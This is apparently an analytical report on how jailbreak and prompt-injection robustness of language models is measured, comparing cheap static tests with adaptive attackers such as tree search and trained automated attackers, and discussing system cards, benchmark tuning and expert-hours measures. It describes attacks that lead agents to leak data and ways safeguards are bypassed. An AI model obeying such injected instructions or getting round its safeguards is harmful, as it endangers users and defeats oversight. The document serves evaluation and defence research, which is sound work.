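Both tests also used the same requests and judges. If the judges mistook many of one model's harmless answers for harmful ones, that error would have raised its score in both tests and made the two rankings look more alike.

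The most important limit of this evidence is that the models range from very robust to almost defenseless. Any reasonable test can tell those extremes apart, and such pairs raise the correlation. The correlation would usually be lower in a narrower group, an effect statisticians call restriction of range, and someone choosing a model normally compares only a few good ones.

Here is an invented example with twelve models, assuming that the scores are free of noise:

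| Model | Harmful answers to 300 plain requests | ASR, strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40% |
| B | 2 | 32% |
| C | 3 | 25% |
| D | 4 | 18% |
| E to L | 6 to 150 | 55% to 99%, in the same order |

The plain test puts 60 of the 66 pairs in the right order. Tau is 0.82 and the Spearman correlation is 0.93, almost the same as in *Fast Proxies*. But the six wrong pairs are all among the four best models, which the plain test ranks in reverse order. A buyer who relied on this test would choose A, whose ASR under attack is more than twice D's.

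Nothing suggests that the errors in *Fast Proxies* were this concentrated, but its correlations can't rule that out. Checking would require reporting tau separately for the most robust models.

### What happens when the models are close

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compares newer and larger models, with and without jailbreaks. In its test of basic safety, 15 of 18 models answered no more than 3% of plain requests. Under a set of known jailbreaks, the 18 models answered between 0.07% and 45.33%. In the published averages, 86 pairs of models are in the same order with and without jailbreaks, 56 are in opposite orders, and 11 are tied, which gives a tau of only 0.20.

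A second test in the same study used science questions and 13 of the models. The plain scores were even closer together, between 23% and 29%, while the scores under attack ranged from 2% to 55%. This time 58 of the 78 pairs reversed, for a tau of −0.49:

| Model | Plain requests | Known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.33% (1) | 51.79% (11) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 23.89% (3) | 55.33% (13) |
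| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.77% (9) | 1.64% (1) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.69% (12) | 6.17% (2) |
| Qwen3-Max | 29.2% (13) | 6.44% (3) |

Restriction of range doesn't explain a clearly negative tau, because it would only bring tau close to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave far fewer harmful answers with an attack than without one, which suggests that it detected the jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues saw the same pattern in three models and regard safety on plain requests and robustness to jailbreaks as related but separate properties. Judging errors may also have contributed, since many of the plain science questions may be hard to classify as harmful or harmless.

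These results show that a high correlation among older, more varied models may not carry over to the current leaders. They don't refute *Fast Proxies*, because the attacked score in *ForesightSafety Bench* comes from a fairly cheap test. It averages over known jailbreaks instead of counting a request as broken when any of 727 prompts succeeds.

### A model with a common factor

A small mathematical model can account for both the good and the bad results. Suppose each defense has a general weakness w, which affects how it does in every test, and a hidden gap of its own. Measure everything in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a harmful answer, so that multiplying the odds means adding a constant. Then

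cheap score = w

strong score = w + s + g

where s is the average increase under the strong attack, and g is how far this defense's hidden gap lies above or below that average. Since s is the same for every defense, it cancels when we compare two of them. The order survives unless the difference in g outweighs the difference in w.

If w and g are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected share of pairs that reverse depends only on how much each one varies:

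share reversed = arctan(spread of g / spread of w) / π

Here "spread" means the standard deviation, and the angle is in radians. The tau of 0.83 in *Fast Proxies* corresponds to hidden gaps that vary about 27% as much as general weakness does. The next table keeps those gaps and narrows the range of the models being compared:

| Spread of general weakness | Pairs reversed | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| As in *Fast Proxies* | 8.5% | 0.83 |
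| Half as wide | 16% | 0.68 |
| A quarter as wide | 26% | 0.47 |
| A tenth as wide | 39% | 0.22 |

The cheap test is equally good in every row, and only the choice of models changes. The image classifiers followed a similar pattern for a different reason. A single gradient attack reached a tau of 0.88 among models with similar hidden gaps, but only 0.23 once the models with large gaps were included.

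Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their exam model to eight benchmarks and up to 192 language models. One common factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, and three factors explained 77%. Models that did well on the harmful requests in HarmBench also did well on those in SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. But the same models tended to refuse harmless requests more often, so these benchmarks partly measure general caution.

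AdvBench, the source of the 300 requests in *Fast Proxies*, belonged to a different factor from HarmBench, although the two factors had a correlation of 0.65. AdvBench shared its factor with a benchmark of health questions. Both use keyword matching as the judge, so the factor may partly reflect the judge and not the models. Either way, two sets of plain requests can give noticeably different rankings even without an attack.

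### Why the order decays when developers tune to the test

Developers can also lower the cheap score directly, for instance by training on the public requests or adjusting a filter until it catches them. If t is the reduction that doesn't carry over to other attacks, then

cheap score = w − t

If every developer gains the same t, it cancels, as s does. The ranking gets less accurate when some developers tune more than others. With the same hidden gaps as before, and t unrelated to w and g, 17% of pairs reverse if t varies half as much as general weakness, 26% if it varies equally, and 36% if it varies twice as much. More requests from the same public set would not help, because the cheap test would only measure w − t more precisely.

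If the amount a defense gains from being tuned to a cheap benchmark is unrelated to its real strength, tuning can make the benchmark's ranking useless but won't systematically reverse it. A systematic reversal requires the weakest defenses to gain the most, which could happen if developers who have no real improvement focus on tuning to the benchmark instead.

There is some evidence that tuning varies between filters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety filters on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Every filter did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall, lost 57.2 points, while Nemotron-Safety-8B lost about 41. The new prompts may have been harder, which would explain a general drop, but the drops differed by about 16 points, enough to change a ranking.

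Models can also be tuned against known jailbreaks. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) reports that some models scored as safer under four well-known attacks than under no attack, and attributes this to DeepSeek's safety training against common jailbreak templates. If so, a test that uses old templates would favor models that were trained on them.

This helps reconcile *Fast Proxies* with a remark by Nasr and colleagues that defenses with near-zero scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. The two claims concern different groups. The 33 models varied widely in general weakness, and most of their developers were probably not competing for the lowest score on those 300 requests. Researchers who publish a new defense usually are competing for a low score, and a defense that doesn't reach one may never be published. So published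 defenses all score close to zero on cheap tests, and the remaining differences between them come largely from tuning and chance.

The remark also rests on experience rather than a measured correlation. In the team's comparison on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two defenses with a static score of 0% were also the two most robust under the adaptive search, although one was only a point ahead of the next defense. A near-zero score on a public test is better read as uninformative than as a bad sign.

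### Later attempts to predict expensive results

No one seems to have repeated *Fast Proxies* with large models, filters and adaptive attacks. Later studies cover parts of the question.

The closest test on frontier models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. One attack rephrased each request once to make it persuasive, without feedback from the model. The other used a tree search, which tries many prompts and develops the promising ones. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judges agreed that it was.

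| Model | One persuasive prompt | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% |

The cheap attack and the expensive tree search rank the three models in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in six. Their agreement on Fable 5 is convincing. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 differ by only 18 requests under the tree search, which is well within chance, so the search doesn't really confirm their order. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have made Fable 5.1 look weaker under both attacks. The cheap attack greatly exaggerated the differences between models, which varied 18-fold under it but less than twofold under the tree search.

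Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried to predict a model's ASR from its similarity to previously tested models. They sent every model the same prompts, converted the responses into lists of numbers, and used these to map the models, placing those with similar responses close together. They then predicted a new model's ASR from its neighbors on the map and its own results on the few prompts it had answered.

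With about 50 prompts instead of 2,622, the method scored 0.94 out of 1 at picking out the most vulnerable quarter of the 79 models, where random guessing would score about 0.25. The map helped most with five prompts or fewer. With 50 prompts, the model's own results made up 84% of the prediction on average. Even harmless prompts placed the models about as usefully as a typical category of harmful ones, which supports the idea of a common factor. But Helm and colleagues predicted the results of a longer static test of single prompts, not of a stronger attack.

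The same is true of the shortest tests by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. With about ten prompts, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, their rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on three benchmarks. They caution that reproducing a benchmark's rankings doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. SABER similarly uses 100 attempts with one attack to forecast the results of 1,000 attempts with the same attack.

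*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) saves money by running expensive attacks only once, while building the benchmark, and then sending the resulting prompts to every model. These prompts should resemble a strong attack more than plain requests do. But they are still a static test, and developers can tune to them once they are public.

A cheap measure can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines scores that use a model's internal state to estimate how harmful a prompt is. A score that was good at recognizing harmful intent could still rank prompts in the opposite order to their success as jailbreaks. One likely reason is that effective jailbreaks suppress the internal signal. The study ranks prompts, not defenses, but anyone ranking defenses by an internal score would first need to check it against real attacks.

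### Screening cheaply and testing the leaders

A tester can use a cheap test to remove the weak models, then rank the rest with the strong attack. In the invented example, the plain test ranks its top four models in reverse order, but a tester who keeps all four will still find D, the most robust. Keeping only two would discard D. Based on the compute figures in *Fast Proxies*, keeping four takes about 580 processor hours instead of 1,730.

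Researchers also use such screens for other kinds of evaluation. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) describes two ways to choose among many candidate programs for AI agents. A cascade tries every candidate on 20% of the tasks and gives the full test only to those that reach the top quarter. If exactly a quarter pass, this takes 40% as many task runs as testing every candidate in full. Successive halving removes candidates in several rounds, and in the study it kept 30 candidates after 30 tasks, 15 after 60, eight after 120 and one after 300. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) adapts successive halving to tasks that cost different amounts of money.

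These screens use a small part of the same test that decides the final result, so their errors come mostly from chance and shrink as the sample grows. Plain requests and strong attacks are different tests, so using more plain requests reduces the noise but doesn't correct for the hidden gaps or the tuning.

Two related systems screen methods of safety training. *Safin-1.5* (2026) gives each method a short trial and keeps those that lower the ASR most. If the current model already has a low ASR on the usual attacks, the trial uses harder ones so that the methods don't all score near zero. *Safin-1.5* also rejects any method that raises the ASR on the usual attacks by more than a set amount. *ReSI* (2026) adds a second trial for methods with small early gains, in case they need more data to work. By default, this trial uses 2,048 successful attacks instead of 512.

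A screen discards the best defense when that defense has an unremarkable cheap score and an unusually small hidden gap. In the common-factor model, the risk depends on how far a defense trails the leader on the cheap test. A defense that trails by 2.3 times the standard deviation of the hidden gaps has about a 5% chance of being safer than the leader, and the chance rises to 36% if it trails by only half a standard deviation. The cutoff should therefore depend on the size of the lead, since a fixed number of finalists can be too small when many scores are close.

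*ForesightSafety Bench* tested models with both plain requests and jailbreaks, and using the plain requests to choose which models to test with jailbreaks would have had mixed results. Keeping the six lowest-scoring of 18 models on basic safety would have retained Claude Haiku 4.5, the most robust to jailbreaks, but dropped Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second most robust. Keeping the five lowest-scoring of 13 models on the science questions would have dropped all five of the most robust models.

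Cheap screens are especially likely to wrongly drop some kinds of defense. A screen with one attempt per request may drop a defense whose failures are concentrated on a few requests, even if that defense would do better than the others after 100 attempts. A screen with public prompts favors defenses tuned to those prompts, and each one that gets through can take the place of a better one. Using two different kinds of cheap test, such as plain requests and embedding-space attacks, and keeping any defense that does well in either reduces these risks but leaves more finalists.

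The tester can also measure how often the screen fails. *Screen Before You Add* (2026), a study of how to choose models to combine, counts the candidates that its early stopping rule rejected but a full evaluation would have kept. A jailbreak tester could estimate this by running the strong attack on a few randomly chosen rejects. If one of them beats the finalists, the cutoff was too strict or the cheap test was measuring something other than resistance to the strong attack. If none does, a small sample gives only weak reassurance. A tester who checks three of 20 rejects would miss a single wrongly discarded defense 85% of the time.

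## How developers, public evaluators and leaderboards compare models

Few people who choose a model run their own jailbreak tests. They rely on figures that developers publish at release and on those from public bodies and leaderboards. Many of these figures come from fixed attacks or a few attempts, and the harder tests usually cover only one company's models.

### What a system card compares

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model to explain how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, includes these six tests of jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and prompt injection:

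| Test | Budget | Does the attack adapt? | Filters | Other models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Single prompts | No | Off | Earlier Claude models |
| Gray Swan benchmark, prompt injection | Up to 15 attempts | No, fixed attacks | Partly on | Earlier Claude models and rivals |
| Shade attacker, prompt injection | 200 attempts per scenario | Trained on the test scenarios | On and off | Earlier Claude models |
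| Browser attacks, prompt injection | 10 attempts per scenario | No, written against an older model | On and off | Earlier Claude models |
| Automated attacker, cyber misuse | 400 calls | Yes | On | Earlier Claude models |
| Human testers, cyber misuse | About 74 hours | Yes | On | Earlier models, same tasks |

Only the Gray Swan benchmark includes other companies' models. In February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only AI developer that publishes numbers for prompt injection, so readers can rarely compare two companies' own tests. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula has compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is about how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not which model is safer.

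Even plain harmful requests can rank models differently depending on the setup. Anthropic tests requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, first with no system prompt and then with the safety instructions from its chat product. The table shows the share of responses that helped with the harm, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | No system prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% (1) | 0.46% (1) |
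| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% (2) | 0.80% (3) |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% (3) | 1.46% (4) |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (4) | 0.47% (2) |

Fable 5.1 moves from last place to a near tie for first, and Kendall's tau between the two columns is only 0.33. Without a system prompt, most of its gap to Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the request and then give related practical details. The chat product's instructions largely prevented this. A company that builds its own service on the model would have to supply similar instructions to get the second ranking.

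A model that resists prompt injection also won't necessarily refuse a malicious user. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, the new model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But without the production filters, it refused malicious agentic requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, also from September, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company bases this on offline tests and its program of internal and external jailbreak testing. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and Sol refuses 59%. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack gives ASRs of 8.5% for Astra and 41% for Sol.

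Astra leads by 32.5 points, so it would still be safer in the worst case unless the strongest attacks lowered its score by over 32.5 points more than they lowered Sol's. This could happen if the new safety training closely resembled the test set, but it would take a lot of tuning. The figures are better evidence about the models than about the products, because OpenAI also uses classifiers to catch harmful exchanges. It had already strengthened these classifiers for GPT-5.6, so the difference an attacker encounters may be smaller.

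### Leaderboards built from competitions

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, gave researchers common sets of harmful requests and common ways to judge the answers. Platforms that combine static and adversarial tests have appeared since then, according to *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026). The weakness of a fixed public set is that developers can tune to it. Competitions for new attacks are one way to avoid this.

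The security company Gray Swan does this for prompt injection. It built its benchmark with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI developers. Participants in public competitions wrote the attacks, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that worked on many different models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen, and a successful attack does serious damage, such as leaking private data. Anthropic published these results in September:

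| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The order is the same at all three budgets. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Fifteen attempts is still a small number. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the ASR of Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% at one attempt to 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. Nearly half of the final figure came after the tenth attempt, so a table that ends at 15 can miss much of the increase. It may also miss changes in how the models rank, which can occur with more attempts.

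Gray Swan regularly holds new competitions and updates the benchmark, but some old attacks remain. Anthropic added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its September results, which suggests that about 1,130 of the 1,804 attacks were already in use. A developer who had trained on past attacks would have an advantage on the older ones. Separate scores for the old and new attacks would show whether this had happened.

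Updates to the test also make scores from different months incomparable. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's attack success rate at 15 attempts as 2.0%. In September it was 4.8%. The attacks and filters used in the test had changed, so the model hadn't necessarily become weaker. Comparing Fable 5.1's September score with Opus 5's July score would make the improvement look about twofold, when it is about fivefold on the September scores for both models.

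Participants in jailbreak competitions tailor their attacks to the competition's models, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't in the competition. Anthropic now leaves the targeted models out of the ranking, which makes the comparison fairer. But the benchmark then measures how well models resist attacks developed on other models, which is easier than resisting an attacker who is working on them directly.

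The filters weren't matched either. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers but without its special protections against prompt injection. It tested rivals through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic's claim that all its models are substantially more robust than other frontier models is therefore based on somewhat different setups. The large leads could easily remain if the safeguards were matched, but Fable 5's 2.7-point lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash might not.

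### A stronger attacker in the same scenarios

The same system card has unusually direct evidence on whether a stronger attack changes how models rank. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones in the same scenarios. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 attempts per scenario.

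The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded against each model with extended thinking on. Probes are an extra filter that reads whatever the agent receives from its tools and flags hidden instructions.

| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (1) | 19.47% (1) | 15.76% (2) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (2) | 90.93% (4) | 18.21% (3) |
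| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (3) | 56.87% (2) | 12.80% (1) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (4) | 86.87% (3) | 34.09% (4) |

Opus 5 falls from second place to last against the newer attacker. Its ASR rises by 88 points, compared with 19 for Sonnet 5, so the older attack underestimated Opus 5's ASR by much more. Adding the probes changes the order again. Kendall's tau between any two of the three columns is 0.33, meaning they order two of the six pairs of models differently.

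The number of attempts was 200 in every case, so it can't explain the change. The difference was how well Gray Swan had trained the attacker. Even the older attacker was not a low-effort test by the standards of most published studies.

Extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers, also had opposite effects under the two attackers. Against the older one, it lowered Opus 5's ASR from 3.61% to 2.68% and raised Sonnet 5's from 0.15% to 0.3%. Against the newer one, it raised Opus 5's from 84.94% to 90.93% and lowered Sonnet 5's from 40.30% to 19.47%. A developer who used the older attacker to choose a setting would have picked the one with the higher ASR against the newer attacker for both models. Sonnet 5's increase under the older attacker may be noise, however.

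Counting scenarios instead of attempts hides most of the difference between the models. The newer attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios against Sonnet 5, in 38 against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against the other two. Nearly every model is at or close to the maximum, so the share of attempts that succeed gives the more useful ranking here.

It isn't clear, though, which models the table ranks. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as possibly involving cyberattacks, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer it instead. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, 99% of those sent to Fable 5, 57% of those sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5. With the newer attacker, it answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came from Opus 4.8's answers, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable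 5.1 answered itself.

That result doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 alone would have ranked first, because the classifier chose which requests to pass on and may have picked the more dangerous ones. The figure that includes the older model is the right one for someone who uses the product, since an attacker can exploit either model, but it's nearly useless to a researcher who wants to know whether newer training made the model more robust. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

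Public reports of jailbreaks can have the same problem. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined a researcher's examples of a Fable 5 jailbreak and concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs. The company judged that the rest contained only general information from public sources, so the dispute was partly about what counts as a success.

The ranking also depends on the kind of task. When Shade attacked the same four models while they operated a computer through its screen, Fable 5.1 had the lowest ASR (0.07%), followed by Opus 5 (0.18%), Sonnet 5 (2.25%) and Fable 5 (2.50%). Tau between this ranking and either coding ranking without probes is zero. But only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Opus 5, so the order of those two could be due to chance.

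### "Our least prompt injectable model yet"

Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" when the company released it in July 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He cited the system card's prompt injection tests and red teaming. The claim has since been tested enough to tell which parts of it hold.

Opus 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 is well supported for known attacks and small attack budgets. On the July version of the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate at 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 also did better than Fable 5 on the September version, which had many new attacks.

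The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which supports a narrower claim than its headline's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved the problem. If the scenarios are a random sample of some larger set, the true rate could still be up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. The result is also about Anthropic's own software. In September, on a set of 110 browser scenarios, attacks again never succeeded against Opus 5 with the strongest safeguards on, but they succeeded in seven scenarios with the safeguards off.

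"Least prompt injectable" is harder to defend as a general statement. In September's browser test, attacks succeeded in two scenarios against Sonnet 5, which came out before Opus 5, and in seven against Opus 5, though chance could explain the difference. The coding results are clearer. The older Shade attacker broke Sonnet 5 in seven of 40 scenarios and Opus 5 in 27, and the newer attacker succeeded on 91% of its attempts against Opus 5. The September tests sent some of Opus 5's requests to Opus 4.8, so they don't cleanly refute a claim about Opus 5 itself, but Anthropic notes that some of the newer attacker's successes were against Opus 5 directly.

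Results that Anthropic reported a month earlier, in June, had already shown that the top model on the Gray Swan benchmark might not rank first on other tests. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer filters, had the best result yet on the benchmark. On the company's coding and computer-use tests, however, it scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Cherny's claim would have been accurate if it had specified the test, in which Opus 5 resisted a set of known prompt injections better than Opus 4.8 did, with up to 15 attempts. That result could help a customer decide whether to replace Opus 4.8, but the claim as worded could have misled someone choosing between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 for a coding agent.

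### Hours instead of success rates

AISI's headline measure is expert time rather than attack success rate. It records how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. The fortyfold rise described earlier would turn ten minutes of work into nearly seven hours.

Measuring the hours experts need to break a defense captures how they adapt to it, which a static test leaves out. Unlike attack success rate (ASR), this measure can still distinguish defenses when every system eventually fails. Hours can also be converted into money and staff, which helps in judging who could afford the attack.

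The main weakness is that testers may get only one or two measurements per system. Suppose two systems are equally strong, and testers search each one until they find a jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour of work. In 25% of cases, luck alone would make the second search take at least three times as long as the first. In only 2.4% of cases would it take at least 40 times as long. A fortyfold increase is therefore fairly convincing even from single searches, but a threefold difference between two competing products would mean very little.

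Failed searches are also hard to interpret. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and the testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. If we again assume a constant chance of success per hour, this result rules out an average search time below about 25 hours, at 95% confidence, but it can't show whether the real average is 30 hours or 3,000. Leaving out failed searches would be worse, because it would remove the best results of the systems that resisted longest, as the average times in the study by Li and colleagues showed.

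The answer depends heavily on what counts as a jailbreak. The same testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that Fable 5.1 had provided only help that its policy allows, but in four cases the testers ended up with a working exploit after also using a weaker model. The testers found no universal jailbreaks in 74 hours, but counting those four cases as successes gives one about every 18 hours. Evaluators who use different definitions could therefore rank the same systems in opposite order.

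Expert time also measures the effort of finding a jailbreak, not of copying one that is already public. The result depends on who the experts are. A team that broke the previous version of a system starts with useful knowledge, so a new version of a familiar defense may look weaker than an equally strong defense the team has never seen. To rank defenses by hours, an evaluator would need several teams of similar skill, each starting fresh on every system, which would be very expensive.

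### Why developers keep using cheap tests

The obvious reason is the number of attempts required. Each entry in the coding table took 8,000 attempts, with 200 for each of 40 scenarios. The full set of results for one version of Shade covers 12 combinations of model, thinking setting and probes, or 96,000 attempts. Fable 5.1's run on the Gray Swan benchmark, a fairly large static test, took 7,124.

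Developers also need to repeat tests. Anthropic regularly updates its evaluations and reports new figures for older models, which keeps the comparison within one system card fair. In September, for example, Gray Swan found that earlier runs labeled "without thinking" had used thinking, and Anthropic published corrected results. Rerunning an automated test mostly takes computing time, whereas human testers would have to repeat 74 hours of work on tasks they had already seen.

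Developers can also use cheap tests to find which kinds of request cause trouble while a model is still in training, when faults are easier to fix. Anthropic grades its harmful-request test strictly to reveal more types of failure. Strict grading is useful for finding problems such as Fable 5.1's answers about drugs, but it makes the overall score a less direct measure of how dangerous the model is.

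A fixed test is also the right way to check a repair, because it repeats the known attack. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that after a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure isn't comparable with another model's score, because Anthropic built the classifier with this attack in mind.

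Anthropic warns that static benchmarks can create a false sense of security, and it has made the newer Shade attacker its main coding test. It also calls Shade highly permissive, because Shade trains on the scenarios used in the test and real attackers usually don't know their target so well. But Shade results exist only for Anthropic's own models, so a buyer choosing between companies must rely on the Gray Swan benchmark, with its fixed attacks and 15 attempts.
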